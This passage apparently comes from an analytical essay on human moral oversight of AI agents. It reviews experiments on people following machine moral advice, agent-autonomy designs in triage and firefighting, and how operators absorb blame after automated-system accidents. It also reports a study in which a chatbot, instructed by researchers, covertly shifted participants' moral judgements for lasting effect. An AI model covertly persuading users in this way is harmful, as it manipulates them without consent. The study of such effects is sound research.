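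The experiment closest to an operator's job is *Robots in the moral loop*, by Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025). For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a command-and-control simulation with an assistant, which was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. Each cadet then chose among five options that divided a war's deaths differently between soldiers and civilians. Sparing all the civilians would result in about six million deaths, and sparing all the soldiers about four million. The assistant recommended the option with the fewest deaths, and 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a person. The assistant then recommended protecting civilians instead. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer, 28 changed it again, 16 of them back to their first choice.

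Some cadets wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, and few explicitly said they had deferred. Yet the robot influenced them about as much as the human did. The study had no group that reconsidered without advice, and the two recommendations always came in the same order, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. Still, the study shows that military training and months of working together did not prevent large shifts in judgement.

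In several of these studies, a human adviser had the same effect, so they are stronger evidence that people rely on moral advice in general than that they have a special bias towards machines. This reliance is still a problem for an organisation that depends on the person to correct the machine.

### Whether delegation erodes moral skill

The influence can outlast a single decision. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings. Their judgements shifted in the intended direction, and the shift was larger two weeks later. Conversations with a neutral chatbot had no such effect. The participants did not realise that the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

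A person who regularly leaves moral questions to a machine might also become worse at answering them. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls this moral deskilling. People learn to notice and weigh moral considerations through practice, and machines can take away their opportunities to practice. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which is about medical training, describes how this happens without any obvious mistake. Each decision to delegate a task may be reasonable and efficient, but the doctor's skill gradually declines from disuse.

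In the human moral decision maker pattern, the person formally delegates no moral decisions. Their moral skill could still decline, either because such decisions are rare, as Bainbridge's argument about automation suggests, or because they get used to accepting the machine's proposals. *AI as Teammate* describes deskilling as the easiest loss to detect, because people do worse on assessments that used to show their competence. Moral deskilling is harder to detect this way, because a hospital can test whether a surgeon still sutures well much more easily than it can test whether she still notices when a repair conflicts with a patient's wishes.

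More hopefully, *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) suggests that people who lose technical skills to machines could get better at judgement if they pay attention to their own character and to how their abilities are changing. A surgeon who no longer sutures would have more time to talk with patients about what they want. But moral judgement often depends on technical knowledge. If she has not made a particular repair for years, she may misjudge how likely it is to damage a patient's speech, and so weigh his wishes against a mistaken estimate of the risk.

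Researchers have hardly tested any of this. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) finds that conceptual and narrative reviews dominate the literature on moral deskilling. A direct test would compare people's unaided moral judgement before and after months of work with a machine, and would include a control group that worked without one. The cadets in Tossell and colleagues' study worked with an assistant for long enough, but the study did not measure their moral judgement beforehand, and every cadet had an assistant.

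There is also little evidence that training can maintain the skill. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) describes three pilot studies of structured exercises for people who oversee AI. It reports better moral reasoning and more engagement among participants, but the pilots mainly tested whether the exercises were feasible, not whether people later made better decisions at work.

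### What language models can contribute

If the person's competence is limited and may decline, it matters whether machines still have none. Since van der Waa and colleagues expressed doubts about full artificial moral agents in 2020, language models have become able to discuss moral problems in ways that many readers find useful. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) took dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column, and asked 187 people, including MBA students and a panel of scholars and clergy, to compare the columnist's advice with GPT-4's. They rated the two about equally useful, and 57% preferred GPT-4's advice when they had to choose. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so newer models may well do better.

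These ratings cover only part of the surgeon's task. Someone who writes to an advice column has already recognised a moral problem and described the relevant facts. GPT-4 then had to identify the values, weigh them and explain an answer, without the time pressure of surgery. The ratings also measure how useful the advice seemed, not whether it was right.

A model's good explanation is weak evidence of good judgement, because a model can explain opposite conclusions equally fluently. GPT-4o did this when Landes and colleagues had it argue both for keeping the promise to the uncle and for breaking it. The earlier ChatGPT answers that Krügel and colleagues used sometimes favoured sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes opposed it, although the questions differed only in wording. By the time they wrote their paper, ChatGPT reliably recognised the trolley dilemma and no longer took a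 side. But the trolley dilemma is famous, so recognising it is little evidence that a model would notice an unfamiliar moral problem in the middle of an operation.

The studies therefore give some support to a partial artificial moral agent, at least for spelling out values and arguments. They do not test whether a model can monitor a continuing task for moral decisions, which is the work most likely to overload the person. They also give no reason to let a model decide alone. A language model with access to the patient's records might remind the surgeon of what the patient said about his speech, which she could check. If it also recommended what to do, the experiments on advice suggest that many people would follow the recommendation, whether or not the model gave good reasons.

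## Experiments with human-agent teams making moral decisions

The research group that developed the human moral decision maker pattern, at the Dutch research institute TNO, later tested three related designs in simulated hospital triage, where someone has to decide which patients get beds when there are too few. Researchers from TNO and Delft University of Technology have also tested one of these designs in simulated firefighting.

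### Three ways to divide the work

Van der Waa and colleagues (2021) compared designs that differ in how much the agent decides. With data-driven decision support, the agent offers advice and statistics, and the person makes every decision. With dynamic task allocation, the agent identifies morally sensitive decisions, passes them to the person and makes the ordinary ones itself. The person can change this division at any time. With supervised autonomy, the agent makes all the decisions according to moral preferences the person stated beforehand. The person watches but cannot intervene, and can correct the preferences only before the next round.

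| Design | Who makes ordinary decisions | Who makes moral decisions | What the agent must know about moral values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-driven decision support | Person | Person | Nothing |
| Dynamic task allocation | Agent | Person, when the agent passes them on | Enough to recognise a moral decision |
| Supervised autonomy | Agent | Agent | Enough to make a moral decision |
| Human moral decision maker | Agent | Person, when the person notices them | Nothing |

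The last row is there for comparison, because none of these experiments tested the human moral decision maker pattern. In the triage experiments, people made every decision themselves, relied on an agent to find the difficult ones, or could not stop the agent. The results are therefore evidence about parts of the pattern, such as how well people keep track of an agent working alongside them, but not about whether the whole pattern works better or worse than the alternatives.

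### Triage by health professionals

Seven health professionals took part in the 2021 study. Four had done triage as volunteers, such as with the Red Cross, and three worked in hospitals. In each round, 16 fictitious patients arrived during a pandemic, and the team had to send each of them to intensive care, to an ordinary ward, or home. Patients got worse while they waited, so slow decisions could also harm them. Each expert did one round alone and then one with each design.

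Under dynamic task allocation and supervised autonomy, the agent gave patients 3 points for severe symptoms, 2 for average symptoms and 1 for mild symptoms. The expert had answered four questions about whether a patient's age, profession, gender and family situation should affect their priority, and each stated preference added or subtracted 0.25 points. Patients with at least 2.5 points went to intensive care, those with at least 1.5 went to the ward, and the rest went home.

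Suppose an expert gives priority to people under 60, health workers and parents, and thinks gender should not matter. A 45-year-old nurse with two children arrives with average symptoms. She starts with 2 points and gains 0.25 each for her age, her job and her children. Her total is 2.75, so the agent sends her to intensive care. A 70-year-old bookkeeper without children has the same symptoms but loses 0.25 each for his age, his job and having no children. His total is 1.25, so the agent sends him home. Based on symptoms alone, both would have gone to the ward.

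The rule for recognising a moral decision was just as simple. Under dynamic task allocation, the agent referred two patients to the expert if they had the same score and only one bed was left. If one patient scored a quarter of a point lower for having no children, and so lost the bed, the agent treated this as an ordinary decision. The experiment therefore tested how people work with an agent of very modest moral competence, one that can recognise a tie.

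The experts found triage with the agent's advice difficult and strenuous, and they worried about patients who might deteriorate while they were deciding. Most still felt they had adequate control. They said the agent's statistics on survival chances helped them cope with the time pressure, and all thought their decisions complied with the guidelines and their own values. The researchers did not compare the decisions with any outside standard.

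This feeling of control may be misleading, since an expert could feel fully in control while replacing a professional judgement with a layperson's. When the advice differed from their first opinion, many experts took that as a sign to change their decision. They assumed that the agent represented what doctors in general would do, and one remarked that "all those other doctors probably know best". The advice actually came from ten non-experts, who had assigned care to the patients without any limit on beds.

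Dynamic task allocation gave two of the experts more time for the hard cases, as intended. They had noticed that the agent followed their stated preferences, and were content to leave its patients alone. Five others struggled to keep an overview because they felt they had to watch the agent's patients as well as their own. Whenever the agent put someone in intensive care, it used up a bed that the expert might need a moment later. The surgical robot's choice of route to the tumour limited the surgeon's options in the same way.

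All the experts valued being able to overrule the agent's division of the patients. One deliberately left patients with the agent so that they would get care sooner. This was itself a moral decision, in which the expert gave up their own judgement for speed.

Supervised autonomy made all the experts uncomfortable, mainly because they could not overrule the agent. None of them felt that stating their preferences in advance gave them control, even when they thought the agent was following those preferences. One expert said that understanding the agent's reasoning did not mean always agreeing with its decisions. Four said that the pace and their lack of overview left them with little motivation to supervise. Evidently, people can disengage when too much is happening, not only when too little is.

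These findings come from interviews with only seven experts, and some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. It reports the views of all seven on dynamic task allocation, although technical problems kept one of them from doing that round. It also reports in one place that all seven preferred decision support and in another that three did. Everyone did the rounds in the same order, with supervised autonomy last in a session of about two hours, so fatigue may explain some of the discomfort. But the experts' main complaint was that they could not intervene, and that clearly came from the design.

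### Measuring control

Asking people whether they feel in control is not enough if they can feel that way while following poor advice. In *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds of control and try to measure each.

Subjective control is a person's experience of being in control. Participants rated statements about time pressure, their overview of the patients and the quality of their decisions. The researchers also showed them four of their patients again and asked whether they were content with what had happened.

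Normative control is the ability to make the team follow rules set by an outside authority. Here the rules were a simplified version of the Dutch guidelines for triage when hospitals run out of room. An ambulance nurse with more than 20 years of experience judged which decisions for each patient would comply with the guidelines, and the measure of normative control was the share of the team's decisions that complied.

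Moral control is the ability to make the team follow the person's values. Participants said beforehand whether age, gender, marital status and profession should affect priority. Each triage decision scored +1 if it matched those values, −1 if it conflicted with them and 0 if it was unrelated.

The researchers tested these measures in February 2021, when people in the Netherlands feared that hospitals would soon have to turn patients away. The 21 participants had no medical background and played a doctor who had three intensive-care beds and six ward beds. They triaged 16 patients alone and then worked with the three designs in random order, which removes one weakness of the earlier study.

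Overall, 54% of decisions complied with the guidelines. Full compliance was impossible because the researchers had deliberately provided too few beds. Teams complied most often under dynamic task allocation and next most often with decision support. People working alone complied least often, and teams using supervised autonomy did not do significantly better.

The good results seem to reflect the person and the agent doing better together than either did separately, although practice may also have helped, since everyone did the solo round first. Van den Bosch and colleagues attribute the results to the human having the final word, but participants also had the final word on every patient when they worked alone, and they did worst in that round.

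The agent's poor results may also be due to its scoring rule. In this version, a patient needed 3 points for intensive care, and the agent took fitness into account. Consider a severely ill 70-year-old of average fitness who does not work in health care. If the participant had stated no preferences, the patient got 3 points for symptoms and lost 0.1 for age, and so went to the ward even if an intensive-care bed was free. Van den Bosch and colleagues say that withholding intensive care from a severely ill patient may violate the guidelines. A better rule could have raised compliance without giving anybody more control.

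The compliance measure also has a weakness, because the nurse judged each patient separately, without knowing how many beds were left. A participant might put a severely ill but fit patient on the ward to save the last intensive-care bed for someone who might arrive in a worse state. That may well be the right decision, but it would count as a violation. The researchers believe many participants planned ahead in this way, but concede that they cannot confirm this from their data. More of the simulated patients survived with decision support and dynamic task allocation, which suggests that the higher compliance reflected better decisions, at least under a health model that was not claimed to be medically accurate.

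The average scores for moral control lay between −0.22 and 0.12 and did not differ significantly from zero, so the researchers found no link between participants' stated values and the decisions. These scores do not show that people ignored their values. Under supervised autonomy, the score was −0.14 even though the agent's rule included each participant's own preferences. The score also seems not to have accounted for how ill a patient was, so if a participant who favoured married patients sent one with mild symptoms home, the decision counted as going against their values. Van den Bosch and colleagues attribute the lack of a link to asking people directly about abstract characteristics, which they think prompted too little reflection.

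Subjective control did not differ significantly between the designs either. Participants rated their control about equally in every round and were about equally content with the decisions afterwards. With so few participants, a real difference could easily have gone undetected. The ratings are also hard to interpret, because a participant might think the beds had gone to the right patients without feeling any control over the agent that assigned them.

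These results do not fit well with the abstract's claim that participants who received advice or shared the work "were able to exercise more control". Of the three kinds of control, only normative control differed significantly between the designs. The abstract already lists better compliance with the guidelines as a separate finding, so if the claim about control rests on the same measure, the abstract counts one result twice. The claim could also mean only that these designs gave people more opportunities to intervene, but that was true before the experiment began. Van den Bosch and colleagues call compliance a weak measure of control, since a team can follow the rules by coincidence. The study does support the conclusion that lay people and these agents made more compliant decisions together than either did alone.

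### Taking over a decision from the agent

A final decision-maker also has to step in when an agent is about to make a decision that it should leave to a person. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, observed how often people do this. Their 72 participants, nearly all under 35, worked with two simulated firefighting robots in turn to search a burning office building for victims. Some decisions were morally sensitive, such as whether to put out a fire before evacuating people, or whether to send a firefighter in to rescue someone.

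Both agents used dynamic task allocation, but one was more autonomous than the other. They predicted how morally sensitive each decision was on a scale from 0 to 6, using formulas that the researchers had derived from a survey of 54 people. For sending in a firefighter to rescue a critically injured victim, the formula was:

sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.05 × minutes until the building could collapse − 1.91 if the temperature is below the safety threshold − 0.48 if the victim is close to the source of the fire

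The less autonomous agent passed decisions with a sensitivity above 3.5 to the participant, and the more autonomous agent passed only those above 5. In the survey, people on average became uncomfortable with a machine making the decision at a sensitivity of about 4.2. Suppose the building could collapse in 40 minutes, the temperature is above the threshold and the victim is far from the source of the fire. The sensitivity is 6.47 − 2, or 4.47. The less autonomous agent would leave this decision to the participant, while the more autonomous agent would make it itself unless the participant took over.

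With the more autonomous agent, participants took over an average of only 27% of the decisions that the agent kept for itself and that had a sensitivity of 4.2 or higher. Of the results in these three studies, this one comes from the situation most like the operator's task in the human moral decision maker pattern, because the agent went ahead unless the person stepped in. Participants even had an easier task than that operator, because the agent announced each decision and displayed its predicted sensitivity.

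The researchers interviewed 22 participants, and those who had left decisions with an agent mostly said they trusted it and found it competent, predictable and ethical, so participants did not necessarily miss the other 73%. The figure of 4.2 also reflects how comfortable another group of people felt, so it is not an independent standard for which decisions a person should make. The result shows that people will leave many sensitive decisions with an agent even when they can see how sensitive the decisions are. An operator who had to work out the sensitivity alone would probably step in even less often.

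Verhagen and colleagues also calculated an overall score for meaningful human control. The score was the lowest of five results: experienced control, awareness of the situation, understanding of the agent, appropriate takeovers and a sense of moral responsibility. They used the lowest because they viewed control as only as strong as its weakest part. Participants averaged 51% with the less autonomous agent and 47% with the more autonomous one. The difference was statistically significant but small, with an effect size of 0.26.

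Part of this difference comes from how the researchers scored takeovers. The less autonomous agent already passed every decision above 3.5 to the participant, so a participant who never intervened made no mistakes. An equally passive participant with the more autonomous agent made a mistake each time the agent kept a decision between 4.2 and 5. This is a sensible way to define a missed intervention, but it gave the less autonomous agent an advantage from the start.

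Experienced control, which includes time pressure and keeping an overview, was the weakest part of people's control in 26% of cases with the less autonomous agent and 12% with the more autonomous one. Takeovers were the weakest part in 1% of cases with the less autonomous agent and 19% with the more autonomous one. Greater involvement therefore seems to have reduced missed interventions but increased strain. An organisation that passes more decisions to operators to keep them engaged may see the same two effects.

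Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people prefer being more involved to giving the agent more autonomy. Participants did trust the less autonomous agent slightly more on moral matters, rating it 5.8 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.4 for the other agent. They also changed its allocations less often, and this was the largest difference in the study, with an effect size of 0.63. They trusted the two agents' competence about equally.

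The evidence from stated preferences is weaker. Only 38 of the 72 participants noticed the difference between the agents, and 22 of these, less than a third of all participants, preferred the less autonomous one. The number who noticed is surprisingly low, since one agent passed 71% of the decisions to the participant and the other only 19%, and everyone had worked with both within about an hour. This suggests that people with the final say may not realise how rarely they use it.

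### Explanations under time pressure

In the 2021 triage study, the agents could explain how confident they were, which patient characteristics had influenced a decision, and why they had not chosen another option. The experts hardly read these explanations while patients were waiting, so the explanations probably did little to help them step in more reliably. One expert said of supervised autonomy, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients". In the interviews, when they had time to reflect, all the experts called the explanations useful.

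Van der Waa and colleagues suspect that trust was another reason. Some experts relied on the agent's judgement more than on their own, and people who already trust an agent see little need to check its reasoning. The people who most need an explanation to correct their excessive trust may therefore never look at it. The researchers did not test this directly, and the lack of time may be a sufficient reason.

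The firefighting agents gave shorter, more visual explanations. Every participant saw the options and the predicted sensitivity of a decision. One group saw only this, another also saw how much each feature of the situation contributed to the prediction, and a third also saw each option's possible good and bad consequences. The group that saw consequences took over more decisions. With the more autonomous agent, it also did so more often as sensitivity rose above 4.1, while the other groups showed no such trend.

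The type of explanation was only modestly associated with people's interventions (0.086 on a scale from 0 to 1), and the explanations made no significant difference to trust or to the overall control score. The researchers wrote the consequences by hand, knowing how the simulation worked. A real robot would have to predict what might happen and select the consequences that matter morally, which an agent without moral competence cannot be expected to do.

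### Responsibility for the agent's decisions

The experts in the 2021 study rated how responsible they felt for the patients' well-being on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.58 with decision support and 4.16 with dynamic task allocation. If six people did the task allocation round, the gap could come from two or three of them choosing the next lower answer, so the ratings alone are weak evidence. The interviews are consistent with the ratings, however. The experts felt least responsible under supervised autonomy and did not regard the agent's decisions as their own.

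They felt this way even though the researchers had told them that they were responsible for what the agent did and should therefore stay critical. Likewise, an operator may not feel responsible even when the job description assigns that responsibility. Van der Waa and colleagues consider this dangerous in practice because people who feel no responsibility for an agent's decisions lack the motivation to control them.

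Van den Bosch and colleagues measured a broader concept, moral load, which they define as the effort of considering and applying moral principles. Participants rated whether they had felt responsible for the patients, faced choices that the guidelines did not settle, made choices they would be reluctant to make in real life, and felt uncomfortable. Moral load was significantly lower under supervised autonomy than in any other round, but it was not significantly lower with advice or shared work than when people worked alone. These results suggest that a helpful agent does little to relieve the moral burden of triage as long as the person still takes part in the decisions.

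Moral load combines how responsible a person feels with how difficult the choices are, so the result does not show which of the two fell. A drop in either would be welcome if the person were not accountable. But an operator whose organisation still holds them accountable may feel relieved during the task and be unprepared for the blame afterwards.

In the firefighting study, participants rated how morally responsible they and the agents were, but the main results use these ratings only as part of the overall control score. Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people take on greater moral responsibility if an agent explains possible consequences. They base this mainly on how often participants took over, along with the reasons some gave in interviews. A person might take over a decision because they feel responsible for it, or because the explanation persuaded them that the agent would get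 it wrong.

None of the three studies asked anyone outside the team whom they would blame for a bad outcome. The experiments can show that people feel less responsible for decisions they did not make, but scapegoating depends on whether others also hold them less responsible. Two other studies of how people assign responsibility do not settle this. *How different delegation forms can preserve control in Human Machine Teams* (2023), a student thesis, compared ways of giving orders to an agent in a simulated kitchen and found that each had strengths and weaknesses. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on human oversight, the number of available actions affected how much moral responsibility participants assigned to the overseer and to the system, but not to its developer. It also affected how often participants made the right decision, so their judgements of responsibility may partly reflect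 how well the task went.

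## How accidents come to be blamed on the operator

The triage and firefighting experiments used simulated patients and victims, so nobody outside the team had to explain a death. After a real accident, investigators, journalists, prosecutors and companies give public accounts of what went wrong, and these often focus on the person nearest the controls.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this tendency in *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), first posted as a preprint in 2016. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having only limited control over it. This protects the technology, because people who blame the operator have less reason to look for a fault in the machine.

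The problem begins when an organisation gives a machine most of the control over a task, while a person remains responsible for it by law and custom. A US federal rule has for decades made the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft and the final authority on its operation. The rule has stayed the same even though autopilots now do most of the flying.

The operator monitors the machine through an interface that leaves out much of what the machine is doing. When the machine reaches a situation its designers did not foresee, it hands back control, so the operator has to take over when they understand the situation least. Whatever they do next is easy to describe and comes shortly before the accident, and an inquiry or news report can truthfully call it a human error. Elish notes that this phrase usually means an error by the operator, not by a designer.

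Certification can have the same effect. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. No certificate covers how the pilot and the software work together, even though people are known to handle sudden takeovers badly. If the handover goes wrong, the software has still met its standard, so only the pilot can be counted as having failed. According to *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*, a 2016 conference summary from the University of Miami School of Law, Elish was arguing against the common assurance that a person "in the loop" can always overrule the machine.

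Unlike ordinary scapegoating, a moral crumple zone can form without anyone choosing whom to blame. For example, an engineer leaves a reading off a crowded display, a regulator tests the software separately from its users, and a reporter on deadline writes about the mistake that is easiest to explain. All three may be acting in good faith, and the operator still gets the blame. The human moral decision maker pattern creates part of this situation by design, because the agent does the task and the person is accountable for it.

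Elish also gives a case where the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. When a technician typed certain commands quickly, the machine delivered radiation but displayed an error suggesting that it had not, so the technician gave another dose. The press blamed the computer. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced them to the manufacturer's software. The technicians also could detect the fault only when patients reported pain. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones to appear mainly right after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has time to study the machine.

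### Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were trying to clear a clogged pipe when they accidentally stopped the flow of water that carries heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The automatic systems shut down the reactor and started backup pumps, as designed. But the backup water could not get through, because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier. A relief valve that had opened to release pressure then jammed open, and cooling water drained out.

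The operators faced many alarms at once but lacked the information they needed. According to Elish, nothing in the control room showed that the backup valves were closed. The automatic system received the cooling water level, but no display showed it to the operators directly. They had to infer it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full while the water drained away. This misled them into thinking that the system had too much water, so they used their power to override the automatic safety system and shut off the remaining pumps. The reactor lacked adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of its core melted.

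Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident primarily to human error. An Associated Press story on the nuclear regulator's report opened with the claim that operators had turned a minor accident into a major one, and mentioned only at the end that control rooms are often badly designed. A presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant but also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without the human failures.

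The damage would probably have been much smaller if the operators had left the pumps running. It would also have been smaller if the display had shown the water level, or if managers had acted on the clogged filters, which had caused trouble for weeks. The managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor, and they had told workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and money. The press could have called any of these decisions a human error, but in most early coverage it used the phrase for the people in the control room.

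### Air France Flight 447

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Brazil to France in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. On the aircraft, an Airbus A330, the pilots' controls send commands to computers that move the wings and tail. Normally, the computers block any command that would make the plane stall, meaning its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. If a sensor fails, the computers switch to a mode called Alternate Law, which removes this protection and gives primary control to the pilots.

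On Flight 447, ice crystals blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and one of the junior pilots pulled back on his stick, which raised the nose. A recorded voice announced a stall. Recovering from a stall requires lowering the nose, but the pilot kept pulling back. The wings should have met the air at an angle of about 3 degrees and would stall at 10. The angle rose to 23 degrees and later to 41.

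At 41 degrees, the computer rejected the reading as too extreme to be valid and stopped announcing the stall. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. Raising the nose, which was the wrong action, silenced it. The control sticks also gave neither pilot any physical sign of what the other was doing, and one pushed forward while the other pulled back without either knowing it. The plane hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

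French investigators concluded that the frozen sensors had started the sequence of events and that the crew's responses had led to the crash. They also listed problems with training, communication and the feedback from the aircraft's systems. American news reports focused on the pilots. Only in its second half did a CNN story mention that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on this model, but had not yet replaced those on this plane.

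The pilots had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. More than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the plane was still above 30,000 feet, and in theory they could easily have recovered. But the junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft, where they watched the systems more than they flew. They needed a skill that their usual work had given them little chance to practise, which is the irony that Bainbridge described. The rule on pilots' responsibility that Elish cites is American, so it illustrates aviation custom more than the law that applied to this flight.

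### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to monitor the road and the software, and to take over in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019).

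| Seconds before impact | The car | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Reclassifies her repeatedly as an unknown object, a vehicle or a bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Still looking down |
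| 1 | Continues to suppress braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Begins to steer |

The software had no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not calculate that she was walking into the car's path. By the time it detected the danger, stopping in time would have required harder braking than its design allowed. In such a case the software did not brake hard even to reduce the force of the impact. Its designers relied on the operator to act, but the alert sounded only when there was no longer time to react.

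Uber told investigators that the one-second delay was meant to prevent violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms. It had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated its standard system on 20 variations of Herzberg's path. The system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber resolved the conflict between the two systems by changing the frequency of its own radars and working with Volvo to run both together.

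Uber had also changed the safety driver's job. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and another to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both tasks to one person. It said a new tablet had made recording simpler, and that the change let it put more cars on the road. The NTSB found that dropping the second person removed a safeguard and made the remaining person's job more demanding.

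The investigators also criticized Vasquez. She looked down about a third of the time the car was moving, and her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. Video from the test car made the road look very dark, but on a later night, under the same street lighting, an officer driving the car could see a colleague in dark clothing from 637 feet away.

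The board named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also listed contributing factors: Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described the crash as the last link in a long chain of the organisation's decisions, according to The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash*.

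The website Visual Expert argues that this conclusion contradicts the NTSB's own analysis, which explained how badly people supervise self-driving cars. The board did call Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine less carefully when it rarely fails. But someone prone to distraction can still choose not to play a television show. The board's ranking of the causes is harder to defend. The crash might not have happened if Vasquez had been watching, if the Volvo's automatic braking had been active, or if a second person had been in the car. The board labeled only the first of these the "probable cause", though it states that it does not assign blame.

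Police and prosecutors distinguished much more sharply between the driver and the company. Days after the crash, the Tempe police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. The local county attorney's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the case to another county. The attorney there, Polk (2019), wrote in a letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but gave no reasons. She sent the case back and recommended that an expert establish what the person in the driver's seat could have seen.

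Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023 and that a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. The defence also said she had been looking at a work messaging program on another phone while the show played on the passenger seat. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

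Tempe partly fits Elish's idea. Uber decided how the car would brake, when it would alert the driver and how many people would be in it, yet only the driver faced charges. The protection Uber received was mainly legal, however, and the case does not support the claim that blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests, the company closed its Tempe operation, and LAist reports that other companies slowed their plans too. The Three Mile Island accident also changed the course of the American nuclear industry, despite the headlines about human error.

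### A jury divides the blame

Like safety drivers, drivers of private cars with driver-assistance systems must constantly watch a car that steers and brakes for them. When Tesla released a new version of its steering software in 2015, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that drivers could almost take their hands off the wheel but could not yet give up responsibility. Elish uses this statement to show that a company can promote a car's autonomy while the driver remains fully responsible for the car.

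In 2019, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot in the Florida Keys was looking for his dropped phone on the floor when the car ran a stop sign and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the parked car. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami divided responsibility for the crash between the driver and Tesla.

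The injured man and the dead woman's family argued that Tesla had let drivers rely too much on Autopilot, according to Straight Arrow News' *Jury finds Tesla partially liable in deadly Autopilot crash*. Autobody News' *Tesla Ordered to Pay Part of $329M Award in Autopilot Verdict* reports that the jury found the company had allowed drivers to use the system on roads other than highways. The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla.

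In a statement quoted in Local 10's *Miami federal jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* (2025), Tesla said the driver was "solely at fault" because he was speeding and looking for his phone while pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot. It also said that no car available in 2019 or since would have prevented the crash, and that the case was never about Autopilot. The company said it would appeal, citing errors of law and irregularities at the trial.

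If the driver was overriding the system with his foot, he had more control over the car than the Air France pilots had over their plane in its usual mode. He is therefore a poor example of someone blamed for a machine he could not control. The plaintiffs' case against Tesla concerned the company's earlier decisions about where drivers could use Autopilot and how much to let them rely on it. The driver and Tesla could both be at fault, and the jury found that they were.

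The verdict shows that a court can assign part of the blame to the company even when the operator was plainly distracted. Tesla also had to pay more than its 33% share of the blame suggests. The jury awarded $129 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)* (2025) reports that Tesla's part was about $243 million, which matches 33% of the compensation plus all of the punitive damages.

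The result could have been different if the driver had been the victim. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), most fatal crashes involving Autopilot have killed the driver. Suppose an injured driver had losses of $10 million, and a jury divided the responsibility in the same way. If damages followed the jury's percentages, Tesla would owe the driver $3.3 million. But in most states, people who bear most of the responsibility for their own injury cannot recover anything. The law can therefore make the driver a moral crumple zone, bearing the whole loss even though the jury found the company one-third responsible.

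### What it costs the operator

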